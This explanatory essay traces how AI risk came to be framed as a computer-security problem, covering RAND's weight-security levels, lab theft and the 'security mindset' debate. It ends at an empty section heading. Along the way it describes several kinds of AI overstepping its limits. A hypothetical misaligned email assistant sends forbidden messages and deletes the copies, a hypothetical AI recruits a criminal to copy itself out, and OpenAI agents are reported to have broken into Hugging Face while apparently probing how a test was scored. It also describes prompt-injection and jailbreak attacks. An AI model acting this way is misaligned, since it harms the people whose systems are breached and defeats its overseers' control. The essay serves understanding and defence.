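# Framing AI risk as a security problem, and its relation to earlier computer security policy

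## What does it mean to call AI risk a security problem?

Framing AI risk as a security problem means describing a harm from AI as something an adversary could cause, and choosing remedies accordingly. An adversary here is a person, state or system that deliberately searches for the conditions under which a defence fails. Since about 2013, the framing has spread among researchers, AI companies and governments, along with computer security terms such as "threat model", "vulnerability", "disclosure" and "red team" (people who stage an attack to test a defence). Governments and industry have tried to make computers secure since the 1960s, often with disappointing results. Whether AI governance can learn from that record depends first on what people mean by "security" when they apply the word to AI, and they mean at least four things.

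### Accident and attack

Engineers usually separate safety from security by asking whether anyone intended the harm. Safety concerns unintended failures, such as a self-driving car misreading a pedestrian in heavy rain, while security concerns deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result differs, he knows the message was garbled on the way. A checksum won't stop an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob.

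*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes the security engineer's task as programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". It contrasts this with programming Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance. In one case, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its mainframes did other work overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN, wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip, and gave the machines the key so that they could check PINs themselves. A man with access to a card-encoding machine found that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card, type his own PIN, and withdraw that person's money. Years of honest use would have been unlikely to reveal the flaw, because people don't re-encode bank cards by accident.

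The bank's case illustrates most of the basic terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an adversary can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. In this case, nothing tied the PIN to the account number. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, such as the re-encoded card. Unlike an accident, an exploit can spread from person to person, and the man taught his to other criminals. A *patch* is a change to a system that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. The bank needed a more drastic change than a patch, so it moved to fully online processing.

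A *threat model* states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what is being protected. The bank's threat model seems to have included a thief with a stolen card and no PIN, but not a customer with an encoding machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as covering both the attacking and the defending side of a system. The term has become broader in AI. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), threat modelling also includes ways a system could "otherwise cause harm", whether or not anyone is attacking it.

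### Why an adversary changes the numbers

Suppose that an AI system misbehaves at random once in every 10,000 uses. Someone who uses it ten times a day will meet the failure roughly once in three years, which for many products would be tolerable. Now suppose that someone wants the failure and can try 50,000 times. The chance that every attempt comes to nothing is (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, so the chance of at least one success is

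1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3 per cent. A script that sends one request a second gets through 50,000 of them in under fourteen hours.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Real attempts may succeed less or more often than this implies. Sending the same text 50,000 times to a system that always answers it in the same way amounts to a single attempt. A defender who notices the probing and closes the account after a hundred tries cuts the chance of success to about 1 per cent. But an adversary who learns from each attempt does far better than the formula predicts. Suppose the failure requires four conditions at once, each with ten equally likely settings, which again makes one chance in 10,000. An attacker who sees only whether the whole combination works will need about 5,000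 tries on average. If each try also reveals whether a particular setting is right, 40 tries are always enough, because the attacker can find the settings one at a time. The US government's cyber security agency, CISA (2020), includes this kind of adaptation in its definition of an "advanced persistent threat", an attacker who persists over a long period and adjusts to the defenders' efforts to resist.

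Once an attacker has found a way to trigger a failure, the probability of it happening by accident hardly matters. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker who controls the route to a failure may be able to trigger it every time, even if it would happen by accident only one time in a million. The number of attempts also varies, because attackers respond to incentives. The same AI system will attract more of them in a bank than in a bakery. *Schneider on Security* contrasts this with component failures, which earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray alpha particles cause at rates no one can control.

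A defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still probably miss the bug the attacker finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10,000,000 hours and finds about 10,000. (Anderson printed 100,000, but his inputs give the smaller number.) Brian has found 1 per cent of the bugs, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is also about 1 per cent. Anderson considered several things that might help the defender. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, so Paddy would need a hundred helpers. Perhaps a new tool could remove half of the dangerous bugs, or the critical part of the system could be made small enough to check completely. The model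 also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, both men will tend to find those first, and Brian will be more likely to have found Paddy's bug.

This is why safety and security researchers work on different mathematical problems. According to Qi and colleagues, safety work typically minimises the average loss across ordinary situations, while security work minimises the largest loss an adversary could inflict. The standards of proof differ as a result. A safety measure that prevents 99 accidents in 100 has clearly done some good, but security researchers largely dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack defeats it.

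### One email assistant, four kinds of security

Take an AI assistant that can read its owner's email and send messages in her name.

"AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from attackers. Lin and colleagues define it in this sense, as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose a stranger emails someone who uses an AI assistant, and the message tells the assistant to find the latest invoices and forward them to the stranger. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the invoices without needing access to the owner's computer. The leaked invoices are a loss of confidentiality, and the hijacked behaviour is a loss of integrity. A flood of junk mail that kept the assistant too busy to work would be a loss of availability. Practitioners call the invoice attack prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration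 on a real product, in which injected text made Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce a link that sent the user's chat history to the attacker when clicked.

It can also mean protecting the world from people who misuse AI. In this case the adversary is the owner, who tells the assistant to write and send 10,000 personalised fraud letters to strangers. She doesn't have to break into anything to do this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. It proposes training the model to refuse, monitoring what users do with it, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and guarding the model against theft.

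Security can also mean protecting people from an AI that behaves like an adversary. Suppose the owner and her correspondents are honest, but training has given the assistant an aim its developer never intended. In pursuing that aim, the assistant sends messages she would forbid and deletes the copies. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment, which they define as harm that the system causes "knowingly", a word they use broadly enough to include a learned bias even without concealment. If the assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong Mr Smith without realising it, they class that as a mistake, and ordinary testing is the main answer to mistakes. For misalignment they want two defences, better training and an approach from computer security that treats the AI as an untrusted insider with limited access. The assistant might draft freely but need the owner's approval before it writes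 to a new address. CISA's definition of an adversary covers individuals, groups, organisations and governments, so including a machine extends the concept. People who agree that a security mindset (the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail) is valuable disagree about whether it fits here.

The remaining sense is national security, in which the thing to be protected is the state. If the assistant's owner works in a defence ministry, a foreign intelligence service may want to read her mail through it, and her government may worry about who built it and what other states are doing with similar products. This was the main sense of "security", along with protection from crime, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security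 risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and leaves out bias and freedom of speech. Calling something a matter of national security also claims priority for it, which is why scholars of international relations study such claims under the name of securitization.

These senses overlap. The AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, so a government that adopts them for defence may introduce a threat to national security. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. The remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that, although aligning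 AI with human goals need not increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in principle, many current alignment techniques plausibly do. The email assistant shows why this might be so, since an assistant that carries out its owner's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to an owner who is a fraudster.

### How the words get confused

Lin and colleagues sort risks by intent, while Qi and colleagues sort them by the direction of the harm: safety prevents a system from damaging the world outside it, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two tests usually agree, but they classify misuse differently. The fraud letters are a security matter for Lin and colleagues because they are deliberate, but preventing them is a safety objective for Qi and colleagues because the harm falls outside the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts malicious misuse under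 safety and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference. Misalignment is also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues put it under safety because no malicious person is involved, while Shah and colleagues address it partly with methods from security. It seems more useful to ask, case by case, who the adversary is and what needs protecting. The security framing applies to any case with an identifiable adversary.

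Qi and colleagues worry that this confusion will affect regulation. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules on the unstated assumption that the term covers attacks, and officials used to a narrower meaning might then write rules that leave attacks out. Something similar happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already worked under a risk management regime for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cyber security, and Congress passed legislation on this in 2022. The distinction is also difficult for diplomats because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both ideas. Qi and colleagues also found that one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama language models used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This is weaker evidence, because a team can work on attacks without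 using the word "security".

Distinguishing safety from security also helps resolve some technical disputes. Critics of research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its own refusals) point out that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is often naive and impractical. They may be right about present harm. From a security standpoint, however, the refusal was supposed to hold and did not, and the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. A safeguard can also be useful even if a determined attacker can defeat it. A hidden watermark in AI-generated text helps identify the output of people who are not trying to hide its origin, even though an attacker can remove it. Qi and colleagues fault legislators for expecting it to work against attackers too. Sometimes a developer has to choose between safety and security. For example, training an image classifier on hostile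 inputs makes it harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### What computer security policy consists of

Better engineering alone has not solved these problems for ordinary computers, and Anderson blamed incentives at least as much as technology. When an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security. Who should bear such losses is a policy question that also arises for AI. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable for harm caused by a model it released with no safeguards, but that if it followed best practice and a user broke through, a court might find that the attack broke the causal link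 between the company and the harm.

Computer security policy is the collection of laws, standards, institutions and norms that bear on such questions. Standards and certification schemes set out what a defender must do and how an outsider can check it. Under the usual disclosure norms, someone who finds a vulnerability privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. Criminal law punishes unauthorised access to computers, and export law has at various times restricted the sale of encryption and of tools for breaking into systems. Incident reporting rules require organisations to tell a regulator, or the people affected, when an attack succeeds. Standards and patches lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds, criminal penalties discourage attempts, and incident reports let other defenders learn from an attack as quickly as other attackers do.

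## How did AI risk come to be described in security terms?

The first people to describe AI risk in security terms borrowed a way of thinking from computer security, but not its laws, standards or institutions. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, was seeking researchers who would look for flaws in their own proposals. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* took as its model the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had written in 2008 about how people in his field see the world. One of his examples was SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner. Customers are supposed to paint it on their valuables as proof of ownership, but Schneier saw that they could also paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

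MIRI complained that people who wrote about safe AI kept asking how a solution would work and seldom asked how it would fail. Some had suggested that an AI would be safe if it only made predictions and gave people written advice. Viliam Bur, a commenter, imagined asking such a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. In his example, the system tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which ends the disease at no cost. MIRI had borrowed the attacker's point of view for a problem with no human attacker, where the harm comes from a search for high-scoring answers that reaches options the designer never considered.

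MIRI also cited computer security as a precedent in answer to sceptics who doubted that anyone could usefully study the safety of machines that did not yet exist. Its example was covert channels, which leak information through something not meant to carry messages, such as how busy a shared processor is. Researchers had studied these channels decades before anyone saw one used in practice. Roger Schell, a pioneer of military computer security, supplied a few more such cases and reasons why such long-term work remains uncommon. MIRI said it did not know whether early work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) would prove useful in the same way.

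### The Malicious Use report

Human attackers became central to the discussion five years later. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. Many of the 26 authors worked at universities, notably at two institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study large-scale risks. Others worked for OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank), and two came from Endgame, a computer security company. Two of the OpenAI authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The project grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford of experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The authors thanked Ross Anderson for his comments.

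The report covered only deliberate harm, from technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It left accidents to AI safety researchers, and excluded mass unemployment and the danger that competitors would cut corners in a race. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a Cambridge lecture given days after the report came out, Avin (2018) made the same distinction between accidents and malicious use. He showed a grid that labelled accident risk "AI Safety" and malicious use "AI Security", with a near-term and a long-term box for each. Three of the boxes held books or papers, and the fourth, for long-term malicious use, held a sad face.

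Much of the report's argument concerns how much labour an attack takes. In spear phishing, a criminal studies one victim and writes a message to deceive that person. This works better than mass-produced spam but takes far more labour. If each message takes two hours, someone working full time can reach about 1,000 people in a year. A program that needs ten seconds per message could reach as many in under three hours. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness, so that more people could carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets. They also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and attacks on the AI systems that defenders had installed.

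*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) divided the threats from misuse of AI into three domains. Digital security covered automated hacking, voice imitation and attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data. Physical security covered drones, hijacked vehicles and swarms of thousands of tiny aircraft that people could not steer individually. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Computer security terms fit this last domain least well, because a public debate has no owner to decide what is allowed, as a computer does, and in an authoritarian state the government may itself be the attacker. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty, noting that a filter for false news could also be used to manipulate opinion.

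*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. One was to find good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use technology (technology that can help or harm), such as computer security, and import them where they applied. The others were that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take misuse seriously, and that everyone bring more kinds of expert into the discussion. Of the practices from computer security, the report recommended red teaming most confidently, saying that AI developers should make extensive use of it a priority, to look for safety problems as well as security holes.

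"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) treated most of the other practices as open questions. It asked which AI systems could be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to have a given property, and for which properties. It also asked whether AI needed its own procedure for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence, including inputs crafted to fool a model, whether chips could prevent copying, restrict access or help auditors check what a machine had been doing, and whether the field needed standard tools to test for common flaws. These were reasonable questions for 2018, but the paper did not work out how far an AI model resembles the software for which engineers had developed these practices, which was the hardest part of borrowing them.

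The most contentious idea borrowed from computer security was restricting publication. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, as security researchers do while a developer fixes a flaw, and whether companies might offer a model as a service without handing over the model itself. They warned that firms might cite misuse to justify restrictions they wanted for commercial reasons. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code could work alone, since a determined and well-funded adversary could steal it. A year later, OpenAI tried a form of withholding when it initially kept back the largest version of its language model GPT-2.

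### Guarding the laboratories

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on catastrophic risks, worried mainly about theft. They expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. A successful theft might let a malicious or careless group deploy the most advanced AI first. It might also intensify a race between projects and leave less time for safety research. By this argument, a developer's ordinary computer security becomes part of AI safety, even if the model is harmless when the developer uses it.

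The foundation had been trying since February 2018, without success, to hire a security expert to help the organisations it funded. Good candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere, often managing large teams, and the foundation's unusual work would bring them little professional prestige. Zabel and Muehlhauser were also nervous about letting an outsider learn their grantees' weaknesses. They suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks should train in security, perhaps at Google or an intelligence agency. They estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, and thought it more likely than not that it would exceed 25 within ten years. One reader replied that the post had led him to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google, which he was about to start.

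*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) explained why an AI company is hard to defend. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Heim worked on AI governance. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop and some access to the model. The Linux kernel, just one of the programs such work depends on, has more than 20 million lines of code. An intruder could exploit a flaw in the laptops or the software, or deceive an employee. Hackers, probably teenagers, used deception in 2020 to take over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Ladish and Heim thought that a company could keep out ordinary criminals with some difficulty, but that stopping a capable state would take extraordinary effort.

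One commenter, who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies, thought that even this was optimistic without a state's help. He believed that secure infrastructure would need hardware and software designed in-house, and that no individual could have full control of any machine. Every change would need approval from more people than the company's worst-case estimate of the number of spies on its staff. Even his former employers had not gone that far, since they relied on Intel and AMD for processors. If he was right that only a state can keep out another state, securing the laboratories would mean bringing governments into them. The programme nevertheless gained support, and in April 2023 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours made information security one of its priority paths (*Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, 2023).

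### Governments and companies adopt the vocabulary

By then governments had started to use security language too. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that are needed to run a model. In August the US agency CISA published a statement titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. "Secure by design" means that the manufacturer builds security in from the start, so customers don't have to add it. CISA described AI as a type of software to which established practice already applied, whereas MIRI had looked to security because it expected advanced AI to be dangerous in ways that ordinary software is not.

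President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights and what their red teams had found. It defined red teaming broadly enough to include looking for discriminatory outputs, which are largely unrelated to break-ins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but security terms remained in use, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the following month.

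Anthropic (2023) took the main organising idea of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from outside computer security. The first version, published in September of that year, defined "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic proposed to do the same with more capable models. A program that could only play chess would be at level 1. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay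 release if its safeguards did not keep pace with its models' capabilities.

Anthropic explained the need for such a scheme at Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn by comparing AI to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly have a rocket booster. The company acknowledged a weakness in its comparison with biosafety, which is that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist and can be studied, while the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had built. It therefore postponed defining level 4 until it reached level 3. Biosafety rules also differ in mainly guarding against accidental infection and escape, and laboratories usually treat theft separately, as biosecurity. Anthropic's "containment" measures covered both escape by the AI itself and theft, and the detailed requirements were mostly about theft. Level 3 required that attackers without state backing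 be unlikely to get the weights, and that a state be able to do so only at significant expense.

### RAND's five security levels

Such a requirement is of little use unless the company knows what a given attacker can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, tried to describe this. It concentrated on weights because a thief could cheaply use the results of an enormous investment. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model might cost less than a cent for about a thousand words. The developer would also be unable to monitor or restrict how the thief used the model.

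RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies. They compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover, and found real examples of most. One needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into. With the experts' help, the team rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 to 5. Eight methods were likely to be feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that prepared only for criminals might overlook them. The ratings led to five security levels, each of which adds to the one below.

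| Level | Attackers the system should likely stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
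| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The output limit at SL4 shows how the size of AI models can help the defender. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If hardware lets only one megabyte a second out of the system that holds them, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, during which someone may notice. The same connection could still carry roughly 10 million words of text a minute to legitimate users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost harmless to ordinary business, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to introduce without severe disruption.

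RAND drew heavily on earlier security work, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risks, and a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Unlike NIST, RAND set fixed security levels. General frameworks had been moving away from these and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND argued that this suits a firm whose losses are mostly its own, but that if a theft could harm the public, outsiders need a common scale for judging the firm's security.

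The scale is least certain at its highest levels, which matter most. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community, much as the commenter on Ladish and Heim had supposed.

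Anthropic's AI Safety Levels rise with what a model can do, while RAND's levels rise with the strength of the attacker a developer can resist. A company needs to judge how dangerous its model would be if stolen, and then which attackers it can stop from stealing it. Anthropic's level 3 corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, with added protection to make theft expensive for states. RAND deliberately left the choice of level to others, and it excluded models whose weights the developer has already published, since guarding one copy is pointless once everyone can download another.

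### 2026

The AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic had modelled on biosafety levels, lost their central place in its policy in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had concluded that some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thought would itself be bad for safety. GovAI mentioned RAND's security levels among the measures this reasoning affected. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered the AI Safety Levels in an appendix of notes.

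RAND's terms were spreading. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first set of requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. In July *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques and know-how behind the models, and identified 44 ways to steal them. Ideas are harder to guard than weights, because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation without copying a file. The paper therefore made compartmentalisation its main principle, so that few people know the whole of any important idea. At the highest levels this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Many researchers would find such a laboratory hard to work in, and the secrecy could also make it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing.

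All these schemes treat the AI mainly as something to protect from theft, but in 2026 it also became an attacker. Models had become so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic, in Project Glasswing, gave one of them only to selected organisations. Then in July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The break-in was a real case of an AI behaving like an adversary, which had been largely a thought experiment when MIRI wrote about the security mindset. Measures against theft are not enough against such an attacker, because a model can break into other people's computers while its weights stay where the developer put them.

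## Is the "security mindset" the right attitude to AI alignment?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. MIRI has advised people doing this work to think like attackers. The Hugging Face break-in makes that advice look prescient, but the advice rests on several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

### What Schneier described

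Schneier (2008) opened *The Security Mindset* with a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave it. He also praised an undergraduate course at the University of Washington whose students reviewed the security of everyday things. One student had got her car back from a dealership's service department by telling the attendant her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she asked whether a thief could do the same. Schneier thought that learning to notice such weaknesses is far harder than learning cryptography.

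He contrasted this habit with good engineering, which he said is about making things work. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. One described choosing a bolt that will break under stress before the expensive casting it holds together. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security professionals consider failures that somebody has engineered. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones. Alignment failures fall between these two kinds, since a system may go wrong systematically even though nobody planned it.

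### From attackers to optimisers

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to explain why a plan can be unnecessary. Coral, a security professional, imagines a program that takes in one kilobyte of data. There are 2^8,000, or about 10^2,400, possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the average wait for a bad one is about

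10^2,400 / (10^100 × 10^9) = 10^2,291 seconds,

and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The blind repetition that soon finds a one-in-10,000 failure is hopeless here, yet someone who understands the program may find a bad input quickly.

Coral's companion, Amber, concludes that the trouble comes from having a clever adversary. Coral says this is almost right, but that the important part is *optimisation*, meaning any process that selects systematically for particular outcomes. A burglar looking for a way in is one example. A machine that searches through millions of plans for the highest-scoring one could be another, even if it bears nobody any ill will. The argument for bringing the security mindset to alignment then goes roughly like this:

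1. A strong optimiser finds possibilities that its designers overlooked.
2. If its objective differs from what the designers wanted, its search resembles an attack, because it can reach the rare situations in which their safeguards fail.
3. Safeguards that hold on average are therefore not enough.

Yudkowsky thought that many people who accept this reasoning respond badly, with what he called "ordinary paranoia". They imagine an attack, block it, and move on to the next. Amber, for instance, wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys. If each hiding place had an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, seven would reduce the risk to one in 10,000,000. But an attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk gets all seven keys at once, so the risk might stay close to one in ten. Coral's solution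 is to store only a *hash* of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still doesn't have a password that works.

The hash removes the assumption that nobody can read the file, and Yudkowsky considered removing assumptions the deeper half of the security mindset. He recommended writing down the reasons for believing that a system is safe as plain facts, without words like "enough" or "too hard". For passwords, the facts might be that each has at least 50 bits of entropy (as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. An attacker would then have less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password. The limit of a trillion guesses needs support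 too. If the system accepts one guess a second on each connection, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections and gives up within a month, the total stays below about 780 billion. Someone can check each of these numbers, whereas "the login system keeps attackers out" repeats the conclusion without giving a reason to believe it.

People who think this way also take small failures seriously. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, discussed companies that sent email from invented addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They presumably thought replies would vanish. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with returned messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Similarly, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system treat any bug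 that might crash it as a critical security hole, because a crash means they have misunderstood their own code.

Yudkowsky applied the principle to AI that improves itself. Someone had told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power overnight, while its operators slept. He answered that a good design shouldn't depend on this guess. He thought the system should stop after a set amount of improvement, however fast it happens, and wait for a person to approve the next step. He also wanted operators to list the actions a system is allowed to take, since any list of forbidden actions will omit those nobody thought of.

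These are sensible rules, but the dialogue's best example comes from a field with a clear goal, since everyone knows what it means for a thief to obtain a password. Yudkowsky had no equivalent of the hash for alignment, and he admitted that his attempt to write down neutral facts about a neural network still contained too much wishful language. He also gave little evidence that the deeper skill is a separate ability which many people can never acquire. When Amber suggests that it is just more cleverness, Coral replies only that the two feel different to her.

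### Lessons from twenty years of software failures

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, was written by someone who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000. Its first principle is that nobody gets security by accident, because a system will have any failure that its designers did not deliberately prevent. Software teams usually describe each new feature with a "user story" about what a customer wants to do. The practitioner made them add three "abuser stories", such as one about a customer who tries to pay minus $100 in the hope of a refund. Most engineers never acquired the habit, but having one or two enthusiasts on a team made success much more likely.

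The practitioner argued that lists of known attacks are useless as a defence but still worth making. One organisation hired the practitioner to test its website every year, and every year the practitioner found that an attacker could insert code into the same page. Each time, the organisation added a filter for the latest version of the attack. It should have encoded everything it displayed, so that browsers would never treat a visitor's text as instructions. Most of the software industry understood this fix only after trying many bad ones, and the practitioner feared that alignment researchers would not get as many chances. A commenter pointed out that alignment is also at a disadvantage because a few people had known the right fix for the website flaw from the beginning, and nobody can claim that about alignment.

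In the practitioner's experience, incentives mattered most, and support from an organisation's leaders predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. But the market seldom punishes failure for long. The retailer TJX paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price soon recovered. The practitioner expected the market to help even less with a misaligned superintelligence, since no customers would be left to complain. People who look for flaws may also have poor incentives. A commenter who had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their view about alignment reported no takers. The commenter suspected that someone who solved alignment would gain great status, while someone who breaks other people's proposals mostly annoys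 those people.

The post's most disputed principle was that real assurance requires formal, mathematical proof, and that such proof is impossible. The practitioner based the claim of impossibility on the halting problem, a computer science result showing that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A commenter replied that the result rules out much less than the post claimed. A checking program can return "secure", "insecure" or "unknown", and programmers can rewrite their code until the checker confirms that it is secure. The practitioner accepted this, provided that someone could formally define the desired property.

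That condition is the main difficulty for alignment. No one has yet given "this system wants what its developers want" a meaning as exact as that of "this program never writes past the end of its memory." Proving a property can also be difficult. The same commenter had tried to work out how to prove that a program leaks no information through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, and had made almost no progress.

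The practitioner ended with a much stronger conclusion, that we should expect nothing less than "total annihilation" from an unaligned AI of great power. The practitioner argued that after decades of experience, the industry still cannot produce secure software, and few complex programs would survive a year of million-dollar rewards for finding flaws. This expert testimony about software deserves some weight, but it isn't evidence of how often training will produce an AI with dangerous aims, or of what such an AI could do. In the comments, the practitioner called alignment an "oblique or orthogonal problem" to software security in many ways, and could imagine people solving alignment first.

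### Pope's objection

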